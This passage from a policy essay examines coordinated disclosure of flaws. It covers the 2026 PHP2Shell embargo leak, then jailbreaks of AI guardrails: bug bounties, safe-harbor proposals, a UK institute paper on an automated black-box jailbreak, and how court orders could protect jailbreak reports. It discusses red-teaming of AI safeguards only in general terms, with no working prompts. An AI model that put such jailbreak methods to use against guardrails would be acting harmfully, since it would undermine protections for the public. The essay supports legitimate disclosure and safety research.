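The experts got some of what they wanted. The law counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, so a researcher's test doesn't trigger a report. The 72-hour notice needs only general information about the flaw. The maker can say how sensitive that information is, and the national team that receives it can, in exceptional cases, delay passing it to other countries. In the most extreme cases, the EU agency at first learns little more than that a report exists.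 But makers must still report a flaw before there is a fix, and the law doesn't include the ban on intelligence use that the experts requested.

Reporting a flaw to the authorities gives away less under the European rule than under the Chinese one, because the European rule applies only when at least one attacker already knows about the flaw. A company in China must report a flaw even if no attacker has found it. California's SB 53 is closer to the European approach, because it makes AI developers report certain harms but not jailbreaks that nobody has misused. A lawyer's request for "all known vulnerabilities" is closer to the Chinese rule, although a law firm has much less use for a jailbreak than a spy agency does.

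### How word of the PHP flaws got out

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its maintainers fixed two critical flaws that could let a stranger take over a web server. The case is an unusually well-documented example of the danger during the time between reporting a flaw and fixing it.

The handling of one PHP flaw began with a long period in which secrecy achieved very little. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of the flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team worked by consensus, couldn't agree on which of several awkward fixes to choose, and repeatedly stopped and restarted. The foundation calls this "a structural failure".

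Then, on 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The PHP team released the fix 71 days later. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, says that the team first proposed the fix on 25 September and finished it on 18 October, and that it touched 390 files. A strict 60-day deadline would have expired on 10 October, eight days before the fix was finished, and a 30-day deadline would have expired before the team had proposed one. Project Zero's 2028 timetable would therefore have exposed most of the web, unless the shorter deadline had made the team work faster. The foundation says that it made the fix its top priority from 11 August and that people eventually worked through weekends, so the team may not have been able to work much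 faster.

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) cites a PHP Foundation board member as saying that close to 100 companies had agreed to keep the flaws secret until the release. Many needed advance notice to prepare updates for their own users. The agreement held until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when an anonymous forum post described the flaws. Screenshots of the post kept circulating after it came down. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person responsible hadn't known about the restrictions. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that people kept sharing the video after Calif deleted it, and that the foundation believes it sped up work on attacks.

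The maintainers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. More than six hours before that, Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built software, published versions containing the fix. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while nearly everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other companies had confirmed attacks were under way. The board member, Nils Adermann, replied that they had seen only probing.

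Lorenc may have been closer to the truth than he seemed that day. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, notes that Amazon later reported some exploitation before the release, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. These reports don't settle whether Chainguard should have acted alone. Its early fix protected its own users and anyone else who took its public builds, but left those who couldn't update yet more exposed to attack.

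Another part of Lorenc's account matters more for guardrails. He says that on 16 October a researcher told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP, and that the company found the flaw itself that night by giving a frontier AI model a basic prompt to look for serious holes. If his account is right, knowing the product's name was nearly enough to find the flaw, which makes Project Zero's 2025 trial of announcing reports early look riskier.

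The leak was much less useful to defenders. Daubois says it got the severity right but most of the details wrong. The most often repeated temporary protection was for the other flaw, and none of the write-ups he read mentioned the protection that the official notice listed first.

Whittaker thinks the secrecy largely held and probably saved a lot of servers, though he adds that the flaws were hard to exploit. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports about 209,000 attempts against the company's decoy machines by 28 October, none of which succeeded until that day. But The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked attacker took control of 25 servers. According to Greig, the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get the fix, so the danger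 continues.

### Where guardrails differ from software

The main benefit of coordinated disclosure is that the maker can repair a flaw it didn't know about until an outsider reported it. When a court orders the maker to give outsiders a document about what it already knows, the maker learns nothing, so a repair follows only if the readers find something new and are allowed to report it.

Most guardrail documents also describe a defence rather than a flaw. A flaw report loses nearly all its value to attackers once everyone has the fix, but a description of how a classifier combines its scores keeps whatever value it has until the developer changes the design, which could take a month or several years. A 90-day disclosure deadline therefore makes sense for a list of unfixed jailbreaks but doesn't clearly apply to an architecture document. Kerckhoffs's principle is a better guide for those documents,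 since a sound design should stay secure whenever it is disclosed.

Even jailbreaks may have no real fix. A programmer can often find the faulty lines in a program, change them and check that the attack no longer works. Zingg and colleagues say that language models have no comparably simple and robust repair. Cheap methods, such as a little extra safety training or "unlearning" (training a model to forget something), don't hold up well against attackers. A robust repair would probably require retraining the model, which is expensive.

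Publishing a jailbreak also protects fewer people than publishing a software vulnerability. When the PHP news came out, website owners could install the update, and some took their sites offline while they waited. Someone whom a terrorist might poison with a chatbot's help has no update to install and may never have used the chatbot. Publishing the jailbreak helps that person only by putting pressure on the company.

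This argument is weaker for harm to the users themselves. A parent who learns that a chatbot's self-harm protections get worse in long conversations can take the app off a child's phone. The warning wouldn't need to include prompts or anything else an attacker could use. The case for telling the public quickly is much stronger in a lawsuit like the Raines' than in one about biological weapons.

A company can change guardrails on its own servers for everyone at once, which is a large advantage over PHP. It also doesn't distribute the fix, so attackers have no copy to take apart. They can notice that an old jailbreak has stopped working, but they learn far less from that than they would from the corrected code. If the repair isn't finished, the company can lower the classifier's threshold for a few days and accept more wrongful refusals, a milder version of taking a website offline.

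Waiting for a fix before publishing an attack makes little sense once a developer has released a model's weights, because the developer can't recall them. Zingg and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce an output filter on a model that people run on their own machines. Secrecy can at most slow the spread of an attack, and the best reason to disclose is to warn others before they release something similar.

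### How people report AI flaws now

AI companies have borrowed the bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's test questions on biological and chemical dangers. Applicants had to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company.

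That is a sensible way to handle a recipe for a weapon, but it leaves out the public half of coordinated disclosure. A researcher who reports a flaw on Project Zero's timetable can eventually tell the public, whether or not the maker has acted, while a bounty hunter bound by a permanent confidentiality agreement can't say that the company's repair failed. A better agreement would keep the working prompt secret for as long as necessary but let the researcher disclose, after a fixed period, that a flaw existed, how serious it was and whether the prompt still works.

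Researchers who don't join a bounty take more risk. Testing a guardrail usually breaks the product's terms of use, so the company may ban the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. Hall and colleagues say that uncertain and inconsistent policies still leave AI researchers exposed. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. But it isn't clear that getting a chatbot to say something dangerous counts as security research, and the policy doesn't bind companies.

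In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban good-faith researchers. The promise not to ban them is harder to keep, because account bans are themselves a guardrail and a criminal can claim to be a researcher. The paper therefore suggests either having independent parties, such as universities, vet researchers in advance or letting researchers appeal to someone outside the company. But a company's promise wouldn't release a court's expert from a protective order.

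A jailbreak found in one product may also work in another, and the person who finds it usually has no standard way to tell every affected developer. Longpre and a larger group returned to this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which calls for a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared system for passing reports to those developers. CERT has long done something similar for software. Six large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to share some information about vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't easily see how well this works.

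Each extra recipient of a warning adds some risk of a leak. If 100 companies each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%, compared with about 5% for five companies. The 1% figure is invented. However, only a handful of companies make the most capable chatbots, so warning them all should be much safer than warning everyone who distributes PHP.

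The UK AI Security Institute has already handled one serious guardrail flaw in roughly this way. In February 2026 it published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026), which describes an automated attack that worked against guardrails at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute gave the companies at least six weeks' notice. Both confirmed claims the paper makes about the attack, so they had evidently examined it before the public did.

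Davies and colleagues explain how the method works in general but withhold some details, including human-written jailbreaks and techniques that make the attack more efficient, to reduce the risk of misuse. They acknowledge this in a footnote and describe the kinds of details they left out, which is more than some redaction laws require. They didn't wait for a complete fix, which may not have been possible, since they think a good defence needs to watch for patterns across many requests. Six weeks seems a reasonable delay for that kind of flaw, because it gave the companies time to improve their monitoring and still let other researchers learn from the paper.

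### What carries over to a court order

The rule that transfers most easily is to repair a flaw before telling more people about it. A defendant in US federal court normally has 30 days to answer a request for documents, which is as long as Anthropic's new deadline for serious software flaws. A judge could let the developer use that time to fix any open jailbreak described in the documents. In the meantime, the developer would disclose only that the flaw exists, when it learned of it and how serious it is. Most lawsuits take years, so a month's delay would do the plaintiff very little harm. In Curling v. Raffensperger, by contrast, a sealed report took seven months to reach the company that could make the repair.

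The developer shouldn't be able to extend the delay simply by failing to fix the flaw. Project Zero no longer lets the publication date depend on whether a flaw is fixed, partly because arguing about it took too much time. A judge is less able to settle such arguments than Google's engineers are. After the month, the plaintiff's expert could read the report under the usual restrictions even if the flaw is still open, unless the developer shows that it is making progress and that a few more weeks would matter.

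Such an order could distort the developer's priorities, as software makers warned Project Zero. Engineers might rush to repair a minor flaw in the self-harm guardrails because a lawyer had asked about it, while a worse flaw in the biology guardrails went unrepaired. The judge can reduce this risk by applying the deadline only to flaws that are serious and relevant to the case.

Limiting the recipients matters at least as much for guardrails as for software, and the PHP case suggests that hints should be strictly limited too. Attackers would learn which language to try from a public motion to compel "the March report on the classifier's failures in Zulu". The lawyers could refer to the report by a number and put the description in a sealed filing. Everyone who receives the secret should get the rules in writing, including what to do if they see it online, since at least one person who spread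 the PHP news apparently didn't know there were any rules.

Secrecy should have an end date as well. Protective orders often last indefinitely, so nobody has to reconsider whether a three-year-old test report is still dangerous. A judge could instead set an expiry date for each document's protection and require the developer to justify any extension. For a document describing a flaw, the obvious evidence is a test of the old attack against the current system. If the attack and reasonable variations on it fail, there is little reason to keep the document secret.

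But publishing everything automatically, as Project Zero does, would be a mistake for the most dangerous material. A working jailbreak for weapons questions might also work on another company's model, or on a downloaded one that nobody can fix. The UK institute's paper suggests a better division, in which the public can eventually learn the kind of flaw, how long it stayed open and what the company did about it, while the exact prompts stay secret for longer.
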